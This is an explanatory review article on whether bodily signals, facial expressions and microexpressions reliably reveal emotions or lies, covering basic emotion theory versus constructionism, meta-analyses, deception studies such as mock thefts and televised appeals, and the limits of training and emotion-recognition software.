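Basic emotion theory holds that evolution shaped a small set of emotions as responses to recurring challenges. The psychologists Paul Ekman, Robert Levenson and Dacher Keltner defend different versions of it. According to *Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025), its supporters agree on at least five emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. The theory predicts that each has its own facial expression and bodily response, since fleeing an attacker and spitting out rotten food make different demands on the body.

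The theory allows for some variation. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compares the predicted patterns to fingerprints. The mark a finger leaves varies with pressure and sweat, but it still identifies the person. Similarly, social rules or measurement errors might blur the pattern of anger without making it unrecognisable.

Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best-known advocate of the rival view, constructionism. In her theory, the brain constructs each emotion from bodily sensations, the situation and concepts learned from experience. An angry person may shout, cry, smile or freeze, and the heart supports whatever the person is doing or preparing to do. Anger would then have many bodily patterns and share some of them with fear. Critics often say that constructionists reduce emotion to arousal and valence. In a chapter of Meiselman's *Emotion Measurement*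 (2021), Barrett and Christiana Westlin reply that arousal and valence are necessary but not sufficient to describe an emotion.

To detect an emotion such as fear, a system needs a bodily pattern that appears in most instances of that emotion and in few instances of anything else. Basic emotion theory predicts such patterns. Constructionists expect many instances of an emotion to lack the pattern, even if it distinguishes that emotion from others on average.

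Ekman, Levenson and Wallace Friesen published the best-known early evidence for bodily patterns in *Science* in 1983. They studied 12 actors and four scientists who researched faces. In one task, they told participants which facial muscles to move, one by one, until each face matched an emotion. Heart rate rose more for anger, fear and sadness than for happiness, disgust and surprise, and anger warmed the fingers more than fear did. A pulse sensor and a thermometer might therefore distinguish anger from fear, if the result held beyond these 16 people.

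### Heart, sweat and breathing

In 2010, Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies covering 16 emotions and concluded that emotions differ considerably in their autonomic responses. She reported the typical response for each emotion rather than averaging effect sizes. Siegel and colleagues object that she gave small studies as much weight as large ones and never defined "typical" numerically.

Their own meta-analysis combined about 200 laboratory experiments on a total of 8,443 healthy adults. The experimenters tried to induce an emotion, for example by showing a film or having participants imagine a scene, and compared bodily signals with a baseline. The table gives some of the average changes in standard deviations, so 0.5 means a rise of half the typical spread in the readings. An asterisk marks an average not statistically distinguishable from zero.

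| Induced state | Heart rate | Skin conductance responses | Systolic blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.37* |
| Disgust | 0.07* | 0.48 | 0.21* |
| Neutral | 0.21* | 0.15* | 0.32 |

Skin conductance responses increased by similar amounts in all five emotions, but heart rate distinguished disgust from anger and fear, much as Ekman and his colleagues had found. However, a steady heart rate cannot identify disgust, because neutral material did not reliably change heart rate either.

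Anger and fear are almost indistinguishable by heart rate. If the changes in both emotions follow a bell curve with a spread of one standard deviation, an observer comparing an angry person with a frightened one, and guessing that the angry one had the larger rise, would be right about 51% of the time. Breathing rate appeared to differ more, rising by 1.47 in anger and 0.91 in fear, but the anger figure came from only five samples totaling 109 people, and their results varied widely.

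The results also varied greatly within each emotion. For heart rate in fear, Siegel and colleagues attributed 83% of the variation to differences between experiments rather than to chance. They tested whether participant type, the method of inducing the emotion or study quality explained the variation, but no group of such factors accounted for more than 5% of the variance in any emotion.

A classifier that Siegel and colleagues trained on all the signals together did little better than always answering "anger", the most common state in the data. It assigned 31.5% of 241 cases to the right one of the six states, compared with 31.1% for that strategy. It recognised only four of 37 fear cases. This was a weak test of what a wearable might do, however, because the cases were averages from experiments, not recordings of individuals, and the researchers had to estimate many missing values.

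### The defenders' replies

Levenson argues that laboratory emotions may be too weak to produce the full pattern. A film clip in a safe room is much less frightening than an attack, and ethics committees would not approve a more realistic threat. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because defenders can always say that the fear in a failed experiment was too weak. It also would not help a company whose product is supposed to detect mild unease in an office, since mild unease may be too weak to produce the full pattern as well.

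The meta-analysis also had little data on some promising signals. Only two anger samples and one fear sample included skin temperature, so it could hardly test the difference in finger temperature that Ekman and his colleagues had reported. Only one fear sample included the resistance of the blood vessels. Nearly a third of the results were for heart rate, which mixes the effects of both branches of the autonomic nervous system.

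Other defenders look for patterns in narrower states. Van Heijst and colleagues read Kreibig's review as showing no specific autonomic pattern for anger in general but some for subtypes, such as anger in self-defence or anger that makes a person withdraw. Kreibig also separated disgust at contamination from disgust at mutilation. These narrower categories may describe emotion better, but a system would have to distinguish many more states, and anyone labelling the training data would need to know what each person was reacting to.

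Some newer evidence suggests that certain bodily states are more common during some emotions than others. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) looked for recurring combinations of signals in older adults watching emotional clips, and found some combinations more often during certain clips. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue could have contributed to the differences.

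The constructionists' evidence also has a gap. They say that responses vary because situations demand different actions, but few of the experiments in the meta-analysis deliberately varied the situation within one emotion, and Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this explanation directly. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a single pattern for each emotion than for the constructionist explanation. *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent*, published in *Emotion*, addresses the gap for fear by examining whether the link between reported feeling and bodily response generalises across people and situations. As its title indicates, the link depends on both the person and the situation.

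Van Heijst and colleagues propose reconciling the two theories by using basic emotion theory to explain emotion, as a bodily state, and constructionism to explain feeling. Barrett and 15 co-authors replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025), whose subtitle, *More Than a Feeling*, signals their disagreement. Even if this division were accepted, it would not supply the missing bodily pattern for each emotion. The bodily state of fear would still have to differ from that of anger, even if neither had to be felt.

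### Faces

The evidence for distinctive expressions looks stronger, though most of it comes from photographs of posed faces, as van Heijst and colleagues acknowledge. People in many cultures can match these photographs to emotion words, but a posed face shows what people think fear looks like, which may differ from the face a frightened person makes.

*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined whether facial movements reliably indicate six emotions. According to its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that typical experiments do not capture how differently people express emotions in real life.

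Their most quoted example is the scowl. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said people scowl in about 25% of instances of anger. A 2026 paper by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* puts the figure at 35% in Western studies, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026). At either rate, a system that detected anger by looking for scowls would miss it most of the time.

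People also scowl when they aren't angry, such as when they concentrate or look into the sun. If a person were angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and scowled in 35% of the angry moments and 10% of the others, they would scowl 35 times when angry and 90 times when not. Only 28% of the scowls would occur when the person is angry.

Actors do not rely on one face per emotion either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Because these were performances, the result is better evidence of how skilled performers imagine emotion than of spontaneous expression. It still weakens the assumption that everyone imagines emotion the same way.

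In the most ambitious study on the other side, Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to look for 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and 70% of these associations held across 12 world regions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that expressions are arbitrary. However, the researchers didn't measure what people felt, and an expression can be common at weddings because guests expect it.

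### Can machine learning settle the dispute?

Cowen's networks learned to recognise expressions from human raters' labels. In their 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues criticise such methods more broadly. According to InternetUA's summary, they reviewed machine-learning studies from both camps and found that the models merely reproduced the researchers' own assumptions and examples.

This can happen even when the code is correct. A researcher decides that there are six emotions, chooses clips that most people associate with one of them, and gives each recording a single label. The classifier then learns whatever helps it predict those labels. High accuracy shows that recordings with different labels differ in some way, but this method cannot reveal a seventh emotion or show that two labels describe the same state.

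Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2005 emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The percentages add up to 100 because the software had to divide its rating of her smile among the categories its designers provided.

Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, tested how much emotion labels affect the patterns a program finds. They used brain scans from 16 people, bodily signals from 46 people in daily life, and reports of feelings from 853 people who watched film clips. For each dataset, they trained one program with emotion labels and used a second to sort the data by similarity, without labels. The second program's groups did not match the emotion categories. On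 the brain scans, the program trained with labels still identified happiness, sadness or fear correctly 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Such a mismatch does not rule out a real emotional pattern. A program without labels finds the largest differences in the data, and in bodily signals from daily life these may come from posture or activity rather than emotion. Azari and colleagues present their work as a reason to question the labels, not as evidence for one theory.

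Their concern also applies to constructionists. In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a study that had reported brain patterns for 34 emotions. Using fewer assumptions, they found large differences between individuals instead of the original patterns, as their theory had predicted. They conclude that researchers should support a hypothesis with several methods of analysis before taking it seriously. The 2026 paper goes further and recommends testing the same varied data, including voice, words and context, under competing theories.

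A more practical test is whether the same patterns recur across experiments. Siegel and colleagues describe two experiments, by Stephens and colleagues and by Kragel and LaBar, that induced emotions with the same music and films. In each, a classifier distinguished the emotions using bodily signals, but the patterns it relied on differed between the experiments. EQ-Radio distinguished four emotions in people it had not been trained on, which shows that the bodily signals for those emotions differed under one laboratory's conditions. The evidence for a general pattern would be stronger if the same trained system also worked in another laboratory that induced the emotions differently.

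A classifier can also succeed with a pattern that no individual displays. Siegel and colleagues compare this to the average American family, which had 3.13 members in 2014, although no actual family did. The classifier labels a recording as fear if it resembles the average for fear more than the averages for other emotions, even if the resemblance is slight.

### Rival causes of arousal

Even if fear reliably made people sweat, sweating could have another cause. How strongly a signal indicates fear depends on how much more often it occurs in frightened people than in people in other plausible states. If an interviewer thought fear and excitement equally likely, and skin conductance jumped in 60% of frightened people and 55% of excited ones, a jump would raise the probability of fear only from 50% to 52%.

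Excitement is especially hard to distinguish from fear because the two can also look alike on the face. Barrett describes a photograph in which the tennis player Serena Williams, her mouth wide open, seems terrified but is celebrating a win.

The heart may take several minutes to slow down after a run up the stairs. Caffeine blocks adenosine, a chemical that dampens nerve activity, and can raise blood pressure and skin conductance even in a person who feels no particular emotion. Regular coffee drinkers usually respond less, so the same cup can affect two applicants differently. Mental effort, such as trying to remember when one left a job, also raises the heart rate and widens the pupils.

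A baseline measured just before the question helps account for the effects of coffee or climbing stairs, which change slowly. It doesn't help distinguish mental effort from fear of the question, because both would begin when the question is asked. An equally difficult but unthreatening control question would help more, if the interviewer could find one.

Fear may also not produce the expected signal. Azari and colleagues explain that the heart pumps more blood when a person is about to run, but not when they freeze and watch for more information. An applicant who freezes at a question may therefore be more frightened than her heart rate suggests.

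### How closely do feelings and signals match?

Feeling, expression and bodily response can predict one another only to the extent that they change together. In 2005, Iris Mauss and colleagues measured all three second by second while people watched a film that induced amusement and sadness. Feelings and facial behaviour matched closely, but bodily signals corresponded only modestly to either. These results agree with the laboratory correlations that Laulan and colleagues report.

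Facial expressions do not always closely match the emotions people report. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of a reported emotion and its predicted facial expression. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, someone who guessed that a feeling was stronger than average whenever the expression was would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

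Part of the gap comes from how researchers calculate the correlation. Comparing heart rate between people also reflects differences in fitness, age and medication, which have little to do with the emotion. Following the same person over time removes most of these differences, but a second-by-second comparison can understate the match for a slow signal such as skin conductance unless researchers allow for the delay.

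Basic emotion theorists can attribute the remaining gap to weak emotions, poor measurement or people controlling their expressions, while constructionists expect a gap even without these problems. Whatever the cause, when a signal and a self-report disagree, the person may be concealing an emotion, but the two also often disagree in people with nothing to hide.

### What hiding an emotion does to the body

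In 1993, James Gross and Levenson published the experiment described earlier, in which 85 participants watched a disgusting film. Those who hid their reactions had extra sympathetic activity, which showed in their skin conductance, but their heart rate fell, possibly because they moved less. A detector that treated a fast heart rate as the sign of a hidden emotion could have classified them as the calmer group.

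Gross and Levenson followed this in 1997 with an experiment on 180 women, half of whom hid their expressions while watching sad, neutral and amusing films. Hiding increased sympathetic activity in the heart and blood vessels during the sad and amusing films, when the women had an emotion to hold back, but had no clear bodily effect during the neutral film. So keeping a blank face does not seem to be stressful in itself, at least for a few minutes in a laboratory.

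The extra activity might help slightly in detecting concealment, but it does not reveal which emotion the person is hiding. Hiding amusement had a similar effect to hiding sadness, so an applicant trying not to laugh in an interview might produce the same signal as one suppressing fear.

The effect is not reliable enough to test for concealment either. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (2020) combined 78 studies in which people suppressed their expressions or tried to change how they felt. The average effects on autonomic signals were fairly small and inconsistent. Siegel and colleagues excluded experiments in which participants were told to regulate their emotions, so the averages in their table describe people who were not told to hide anything.

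## Do microexpressions betray concealed feelings?

Bodily signals do little to identify the emotion a person is hiding. Microexpressions seem more promising, because a flash of fear on an otherwise calm face would reveal both that a job applicant is hiding something and what she feels. The television series *Lie to Me* made the idea famous. No one published a detailed experiment that counted microexpressions in people who were faking or hiding emotions until 2008.

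### From Darwin to the therapy films

Charles Darwin wrote in 1872 that an angry man may control his body while the facial muscles "least obedient to the will" reveal his anger. According to ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011), Darwin claimed that people cannot completely suppress some of the facial movements that accompany an emotion, and that they cannot deliberately make some of those movements when they fake the emotion. Psychologists now call these two claims the inhibition hypothesis.

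Neither claim requires the telltale movement to be brief. That idea came from Haggard and Isaacs, who in 1966 described running films of psychotherapy sessions backwards, in slow motion and frame by frame. Occasionally a patient's face changed from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, or an eighth to a fifth of a second. Haggard and Isaacs could not see these changes at normal speed. *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2018) recounts that they compared the changes with what the patient was saying at the time and took mismatches as signs of concealed thoughts and feelings.

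In 1969, Ekman and Friesen described the face as "equipped to lie the most and leak the most" (quoted in Ekman, Friesen and O'Sullivan, 1988). They thought a liar's easily visible expressions would usually carry the false message, while subtler movements, including microexpressions, would reveal the true feeling.

Ekman and Friesen's best-known evidence came from nursing students. In one condition, the students watched a pleasant film and described their reactions truthfully. In the other, they watched a film of amputations and severe burns and tried to hide their distress from an interviewer. Untrained observers could not tell from the students' faces who was being honest. Ekman and Friesen argued that the telltale expressions were too brief for untrained people to notice, and reported that four experienced analysts had judged most of the recordings correctly.

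Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, object that the report did not name the analysts, describe their criteria or show that they didn't know who was lying. They also offer a simpler explanation for any flashes the analysts saw. A trainee nurse wants to look both compassionate and unshaken, and her face may show the conflict between those aims without leaking a suppressed emotion.

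### A contest for control of the face

The usual explanation for microexpressions is that two brain systems compete for control of the same muscles, in what Matsumoto and Hwang call a neural "tug of war". An emotional event starts a facial movement through an involuntary pathway, and the movement is visible until the person cancels it through a voluntary one.

Neurologists have good evidence that the two pathways exist. Some stroke patients cannot smile when a doctor asks them to but smile normally at a joke, and others have the opposite problem. These cases do not establish that competition between the pathways produces brief flashes of genuine emotion. If it does, the flashes should be more common when people suppress an emotion than when they express it freely, and they should match the suppressed emotion.

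### How brief is brief?

The explanation does not predict any particular duration. Ekman usually gave a range from a twenty-fifth to a fifth of a second, but Matsumoto and Hwang call such figures arbitrary, because nobody had timed the expressions that appear when people try to conceal induced emotions. Other publications set the upper limit at a quarter, a third or half of a second.

In *How Fast are the Leaked Facial Expressions*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2013) measured how long facial expressions last when people try to suppress them. They showed 22 adults 17 video clips, most of which reliably caused emotions such as disgust, happiness or anger. Participants had to keep a neutral face and lost 5 yuan of their pay for every expression. Two showed none. The others produced more than 1,000 expressions. The researchers removed irrelevant movements such as swallowing and selected 109 expressions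 that lasted 0.5 seconds or less. These averaged 0.31 seconds, and at most 15 lasted 0.2 seconds or less.

Yan and colleagues then fitted a curve to the 109 durations and derived an upper limit of 0.503 seconds. But they had already discarded all expressions longer than half a second, so the limit was almost certain to fall near there. A cutoff of 0.7 seconds would probably have produced a higher limit.

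Ordinary expressions provide a better argument for half a second. Ekman and his colleagues observed that smiles of real enjoyment rarely last less than two-thirds of a second, and they later gave half a second as the minimum for emotional expressions in general. A shorter expression is therefore unusual, possibly because the person cut it off. Matsumoto and Hwang adopt the half-second limit for this reason, although they note that Ekman's group never clearly explained the change from two-thirds to a half. They also acknowledge that a limit this long may include expressions unrelated to concealment.

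Researchers still disagree about how long microexpressions last. *The effect of facial attractiveness on micro-expression recognition* (2022) gives the usual duration as 40 to 200 milliseconds, while Chamberland (2023), in *Brief Affect Recognition Thresholds*, gives 40 to 500. The choice of upper limit greatly affects how common microexpressions appear to be. Under the 200-millisecond limit, about seven in eight of the expressions that Yan and colleagues analysed would not count.

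### Faking and hiding emotions in the laboratory

In *Reading Between the Lies*, Porter and ten Brinke (2008) showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral images. Participants responded to each with either a genuine expression or a deceptive one. To deceive, they simulated an emotion they did not feel, kept a neutral face, or masked their emotion with a different one. The researchers examined 697 expressions frame by frame. At 30 frames a second, the total of 104,550 frames equals five seconds per expression.

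With a limit of a fifth of a second, 2% of the expressions, or about 14, counted as microexpressions. Nine of the 41 participants (21.95%) showed at least one. Each microexpression involved only the upper or the lower face, whereas Ekman and Friesen had described microexpressions as covering the whole face.

Yan and colleagues point out that only one of the 14 cases occurred while a participant was trying to keep a neutral face, when the voluntary pathway should have been opposing the involuntary one most strongly. Others occurred while people were expressing what they felt. Fourteen cases are too few to compare conditions reliably, but they do not show the pattern that suppression should produce.

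Longer slips were much more common. Every participant showed at least one expression that did not fit the emotion they were displaying, and these slips occurred more often when people masked an emotion than when they expressed it genuinely. This supports Darwin's claim that control of the face is incomplete. But each person produced about 17 expressions, so someone could slip once and still fake many expressions successfully. Untrained observers also did only slightly better than chance at spotting false expressions.

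Porter drew a bolder conclusion in public. Dalhousie University (2008) quoted him as saying that if someone tells an important lie with dire consequences, "the lie will be revealed anyway". But his participants were reacting to pictures, so the experiment could not show what happens when someone lies to avoid prison.

He and his colleagues next tested whether stronger emotions are harder to conceal, using more and less intense pictures and 1,711 expressions. They were, and signs of them stayed on the face longer when people tried to mask them. However, Burgoon (2018), in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, reports that none of the microexpressions covered the whole face and that only a quarter of participants showed even a partial one. Matsumoto and Hwang report that microexpressions did not distinguish truthful from deceptive participants at either intensity. He and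 his colleagues also ran an experiment on real and feigned remorse, in which microexpressions appeared in fewer than 20% of the accounts and again did not distinguish the two.

### Murderers who plead for their victims

People lying in a laboratory may have too little at stake to feel strong emotion. Ten Brinke and Porter (2012), in *Cry Me a River*, therefore studied 78 people who had appealed on television about a missing or murdered relative. Courts later convicted 35 of them of involvement in the death, on evidence such as DNA, security footage and confessions. These convictions give the study unusually good evidence of who was lying, but not of what anyone felt.

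The researchers expected the clearest signs when people appealed directly to the missing person, the kidnapper or the public. Of the 52 people who made such an appeal, 26 were murderers and 26 were genuine relatives. Two murderers and three genuine relatives showed a microexpression in the upper face, and four murderers and five genuine relatives showed one in the lower face. Whole-face microexpressions appeared only in the genuine group, where two people showed five flashes of sadness between them. Ten Brinke and Porter concluded that microexpressions may reveal genuine emotion but are too rare to be of much use in detecting lies.

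Ordinary expressions separated the groups better. Half of the murderers showed some happiness in the lower face, such as a smirk, compared with 23% of the genuine relatives. More murderers also showed surprise in the upper face (58%, compared with 19% of the relatives). Ten Brinke and Porter interpret this surprise as a failed attempt to look sad. In grief the inner ends of the eyebrows rise, which most people find hard to do deliberately, so someone faking grief raises the whole brow and looks surprised. This fits Darwin's claim that some movements are hard to fake.

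They then combined these two facial cues with the number of words and the percentage of tentative words such as "maybe", and classified 90.4% of the 52 people correctly. But they chose the cues and tested them on the same people, which tends to inflate accuracy. Also, 14 of the 26 murderers were appealing for a spouse or partner, while none of the genuine relatives were, and most of the relatives were appealing for a child or parent. Some of the differences between the groups might therefore reflect how people speak about a missing partner and a missing child or parent, rather than honesty.

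### A mock theft with a longer time limit

Matsumoto and Hwang suspected that earlier researchers had missed most microexpressions by setting the maximum duration too short. They recruited 77 members of the public, 41 European Americans and 36 Chinese immigrants. They randomly assigned 40 to steal a $100 cheque and lie about it, and 37 to look at the cheque, leave it and tell the truth. Everyone earned at least $20 and could earn up to $80 more by convincing the interviewers. Anyone who failed lost the bonus and had to spend an extra hour on a questionnaire. Participants rated the expected consequences of failure at 5.75 out of 10 on average, so the stakes were moderate.

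The analysis covered a checkpoint interview before the theft, when the liars were hiding an intention. An actor in a security uniform told each participant to empty their pockets before going through a metal detector, then asked seven questions. The intending thieves had to lie on three of them. The interview took about two minutes. Two experienced coders, who did not know who was lying, recorded the emotion, start and end of each expression. The analysis included only expressions on which both coders agreed.

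Individual emotions were rare, so Matsumoto and Hwang combined anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness into one negative category. Their reported percentages for 76 people convert to the numbers below. The last column gives the accuracy of calling everyone who showed a negative expression a liar and everyone else truthful.

| Length of negative expression | Liars who showed one (of 40) | Truth-tellers who showed one (of 36) | Correctly classified |
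|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds or less | 1 | 0 | 48.7% |
| 0.3 seconds or less | 4 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.4 seconds or less | 12 | 0 | 63.2% |
| 0.5 seconds or less | 19 | 3 | 68.4% |
| 0.5 to 6 seconds | 33 | 14 | 72.4% |
| Less than 1 second | 33 | 10 | 77.6% |
| 1 to 6 seconds | 15 | 7 | 57.9% |

Calling everyone a liar would have been right 52.6% of the time. Against that baseline, microexpressions were useless with the traditional limit of a fifth of a second, as in the earlier studies. With the half-second limit, they had a sensitivity of 47.5% and a false-positive rate of 8.3%. Only three people were false positives, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 22%.

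The table also gives reason to doubt that very brief expressions are special. Slightly more people were classified correctly from expressions lasting 0.5 to 6 seconds, which the paper itself defines as macroexpressions. Matsumoto and Hwang reply that the effect disappeared once they removed everything shorter than a second. But the expressions they removed included those lasting between half a second and a second, which fall within the normal range and seem to have contributed much of the effect. They also tested the one-second boundary only after seeing the main results, so the 77.6% needs confirmation in new data.

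They suggest that liars suppress their negative feelings more than truth-tellers do, which shortens the expressions. If so, a larger share of liars' negative expressions should be brief. The reported averages imply that about 30 of the liars' 92 negative expressions (33%) lasted half a second or less, compared with 3 of the truth-tellers' 21 (14%). The difference is in the predicted direction, but three expressions are too few to support a firm conclusion. Liars might instead have felt worse and shown more negative expressions of most lengths.

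Comparing responses across questions gives somewhat better evidence. Liars showed more negative expressions on the questions that required a lie than on the others, while truth-tellers showed no significant increase. This makes it less likely that random assignment had simply put more expressive people in the lying group. The comparison doesn't show whether the liars were afraid, concentrating or uncomfortable with the question.

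Matsumoto and Hwang describe their study as exploratory, noting that it covered one kind of lie in one setting and had too few people to test emotions individually or to compare ethnic groups or sexes properly. They warn that combining emotions into one score can exaggerate the difference between liars and truth-tellers, and they call for a larger replication with hypotheses and methods of analysis registered in advance. Their coders also worked in real time, so they may have missed some of the fastest expressions, the kind Haggard and Isaacs could not see at normal speed.

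Both researchers work for Humintell and disclose that it sells products related to microexpressions. Humintell's *Research on Behavioral Indicators of Deception Supplemental Material* lists their paper on a site that offers training in detecting deception and reading people. Their result could still be correct, but this commercial interest makes independent replication more valuable.

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published such a replication. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, cite a second experiment, by Matsumoto and Hwang (2020), in which facial expressions of emotion again distinguished liars from truth-tellers. However, that experiment came from the same team, and the claim is about facial expressions in general.

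*Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2021) provides the nearest independent evidence. The study analysed 16 contestants on *The Moment of Truth*, a game show that asked people increasingly personal questions and ended the game when they lied. A sideways stretching of the lips, one of the action units associated with fear, was briefer when contestants lied. Suppression should have this effect, but most of the movements still lasted longer than a fifth of a second.

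The game show has serious drawbacks as a test. Because a lie ended the game, each contestant's lie came on the last and probably most personal question they answered, so the question could have affected their faces. The lying clips averaged 7.8 seconds and the truthful ones 105.5, so the truthful clips had far more time for long expressions. The "lie" labels came from a polygraph test taken before the show, and polygraphs are sometimes wrong. Shen and colleagues also trained software that classified more than 85% of video frames correctly, but only about 6% of the test frames showed lying, so labeling every frame truthful would have been correct about 94% of the time.

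### Burgoon's objections

Burgoon, who studies deception at the University of Arizona, argues that microexpressions can catch liars only if six propositions are true:

1. Lying causes negative emotions.
2. Those emotions produce visible expressions, including microexpressions.
3. People cannot control the microexpressions.
4. Microexpressions are reliable and valid signs of deception.
5. They occur often enough for someone to detect them.
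6. Once detected, they distinguish lies from truth.

She finds problems with all six. A liar may feel guilty or afraid, but may also enjoy fooling someone, which Ekman called "duping delight", or feel little when the stakes are low. Feelings also do not reliably produce their textbook expressions. In one experiment, people watched the scene in *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson attacks a bathroom door with an axe. Of the 14 who reported only disgust, one showed the predicted expression. None of the 11 who reported surprise did, but the only two who reported fear both did.

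The evidence on whether people can control their expressions is mixed. Burgoon accepts that liars in a mock crime could not keep their eyebrows and lip corners completely still, even when told to. But she notes that leaked expressions tend to be partial or to last longer than traditional microexpressions, and that people can easily cover a feeling with a smile. In another experiment, guilty participants smiled more intensely and showed less contempt than innocent ones, so an observer looking for negative expressions would have suspected the wrong people.

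Matsumoto and Hwang's results, published three months after Burgoon's article, weaken her argument about frequency. She relied on the finding that 2% of expressions were microexpressions, under a definition that limited them to a fifth of a second. When the limit was half a second, nearly half of the liars at the mock checkpoint showed at least one. The results also provide some evidence that microexpressions can distinguish groups of liars from groups of truth-tellers.

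They do much less to answer her other objections. Liars reported more guilt and fear at the end of the session than at the start, and truth-tellers reported less, which suggests that lying caused negative emotions. But nobody asked participants what they were feeling when a particular expression appeared, so the study cannot establish that an angry expression reflected felt anger. The study also did not test whether participants could control their expressions, and Matsumoto and Hwang decline to say whether the expressions were voluntary or conscious, calling these distinctions "virtually impossible to assess". In addition, 21 of the 40 liars showed no negative microexpressions.

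Burgoon proposes looking for stillness instead. In her theory, people who have to improvise an important lie briefly freeze, then look stiff because they are trying to hide their nervousness. She cites experiments in which liars gestured and blinked less. In two other experiments, Pentland, Burgoon and colleagues used software to measure the faces of people concealing guilty knowledge. These people's expressions of disgust, fear, sadness and surprise varied less than those of innocent people, and in the second experiment their faces moved less on eight of ten measures.

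This seems to conflict with the mock checkpoint, where liars showed more negative expressions. Both results could be correct, since answering a guard's questions differs from watching images that may relate to one's crime. Porter and ten Brinke found that people blinked less when they kept a neutral face but more when they masked one emotion with another. Burgoon acknowledges that the cause of rigidity is unknown, but suggests it could be a defensive reflex, mental effort, a pause to take in information or deliberate control. An honest applicant who freezes out of fear of the interviewer might look as stiff as a liar.

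Other critics rely on a large 2003 meta-analysis of cues to deception. Patterson and colleagues note that only 14 of its 50 most-studied cues had a statistically significant link with lying. Matsumoto and Wilson reply that the meta-analysis included no published test of microexpressions and that most of its studies involved trivial lies. They are right that it is not direct evidence against microexpressions, but it does not support them either.

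The two sides also disagree about the stress that honest people feel under suspicion. Patterson and colleagues see it as a reason to distrust signs of tension. Matsumoto and Wilson argue that if both liars and truth-tellers are stressed, stress cannot explain a difference between them. Their argument holds only if both groups are equally stressed, but in the mock theft, fear rose among liars and fell among truth-tellers.

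### A concealed emotion is not a lie

Suppose the applicant left her last job after a colleague died. If sadness shows on her otherwise composed face for a third of a second while she truthfully explains why she left, the expression is a sign of a concealed emotion but not of a lie.

The genuine relatives who flashed sadness on television may, like her, have been hiding emotion without lying, if they were struggling to stay composed long enough to speak. The people whom Yan and colleagues fined for their expressions were also hiding emotions without lying. The mock theft tested lying but did not measure concealment of emotion. Evidence that microexpressions reveal concealed emotion is therefore only indirect evidence that they reveal lying, and vice versa.

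The claim that microexpressions reveal concealed emotion is more plausible than the claim that they reveal lies, but researchers have not tested it well. Yan and colleagues asked all their participants to suppress their expressions while watching clips. Without a group that watched the same clips freely, they could not show that suppression caused the brief expressions. Porter and ten Brinke did include genuine expressions for comparison, and found microexpressions in those too.

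A stronger experiment would show each person one of several emotional films and tell a randomly chosen half of the participants to hide their reactions. Coders who knew neither the film nor the instruction would try to identify the emotion from the brief expressions alone. If they succeeded, and the expressions were more common among people told to hide their reactions, that would be good evidence that microexpressions reveal concealed feelings.

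### Can training help?

Training programmes usually teach people to recognise brief expressions. In a typical exercise, a neutral face shows a posed expression for a fraction of a second, then returns to neutral, and the trainee names the emotion. Matsumoto and Hwang write that people can learn this skill, but in a 2019 commentary on *Electrophysiological Evidence Reveals Differences between the Recognition of Microexpressions and Macroexpressions*, they report that observers cannot reliably label expressions shorter than a fifth of a second. The exercise is easier than real life, where the expression may involve only half the face while the person is talking.

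Being good at recognising microexpressions does not seem to make people good at catching liars. Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues (2020) found that people's ability to recognise microexpressions and subtle expressions was unrelated to their ability to judge whether others were lying. Patterson and colleagues cite a controlled trial of a well-established set of microexpression training tools, in which trained participants detected deception at slightly below chance.

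Ten Brinke and Porter report a much better result from a one-day workshop for psychologists, whose accuracy rose from 46.4% to 80.9%. The workshop covered the findings from the televised appeals, including the longer expressions and choice of words, so it was not a test of microexpression training. The organisers also tested the psychologists on videos from the same set of appeals that had supplied the cues. To show that the skill transfers, they would need to compare trained and untrained groups on new appeals.

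About half of the liars at the mock checkpoint showed no negative microexpression, so even a perfectly trained observer looking for one would have missed them. Treating every negative expression of up to six seconds as a sign of lying would have caught 36 of the 40 liars, but it would also have flagged 15 of the 36 people who were telling the truth.

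## How well can software find and classify microexpressions?

Software can inspect every frame of a recording without tiring, so it might catch brief expressions that trained observers miss. To do this in a job interview, it would need to do both spotting and recognition. Spotting means finding when a microexpression starts, peaks and ends in a long video. Recognition means naming the emotion in a short clip that somebody has already cut out.

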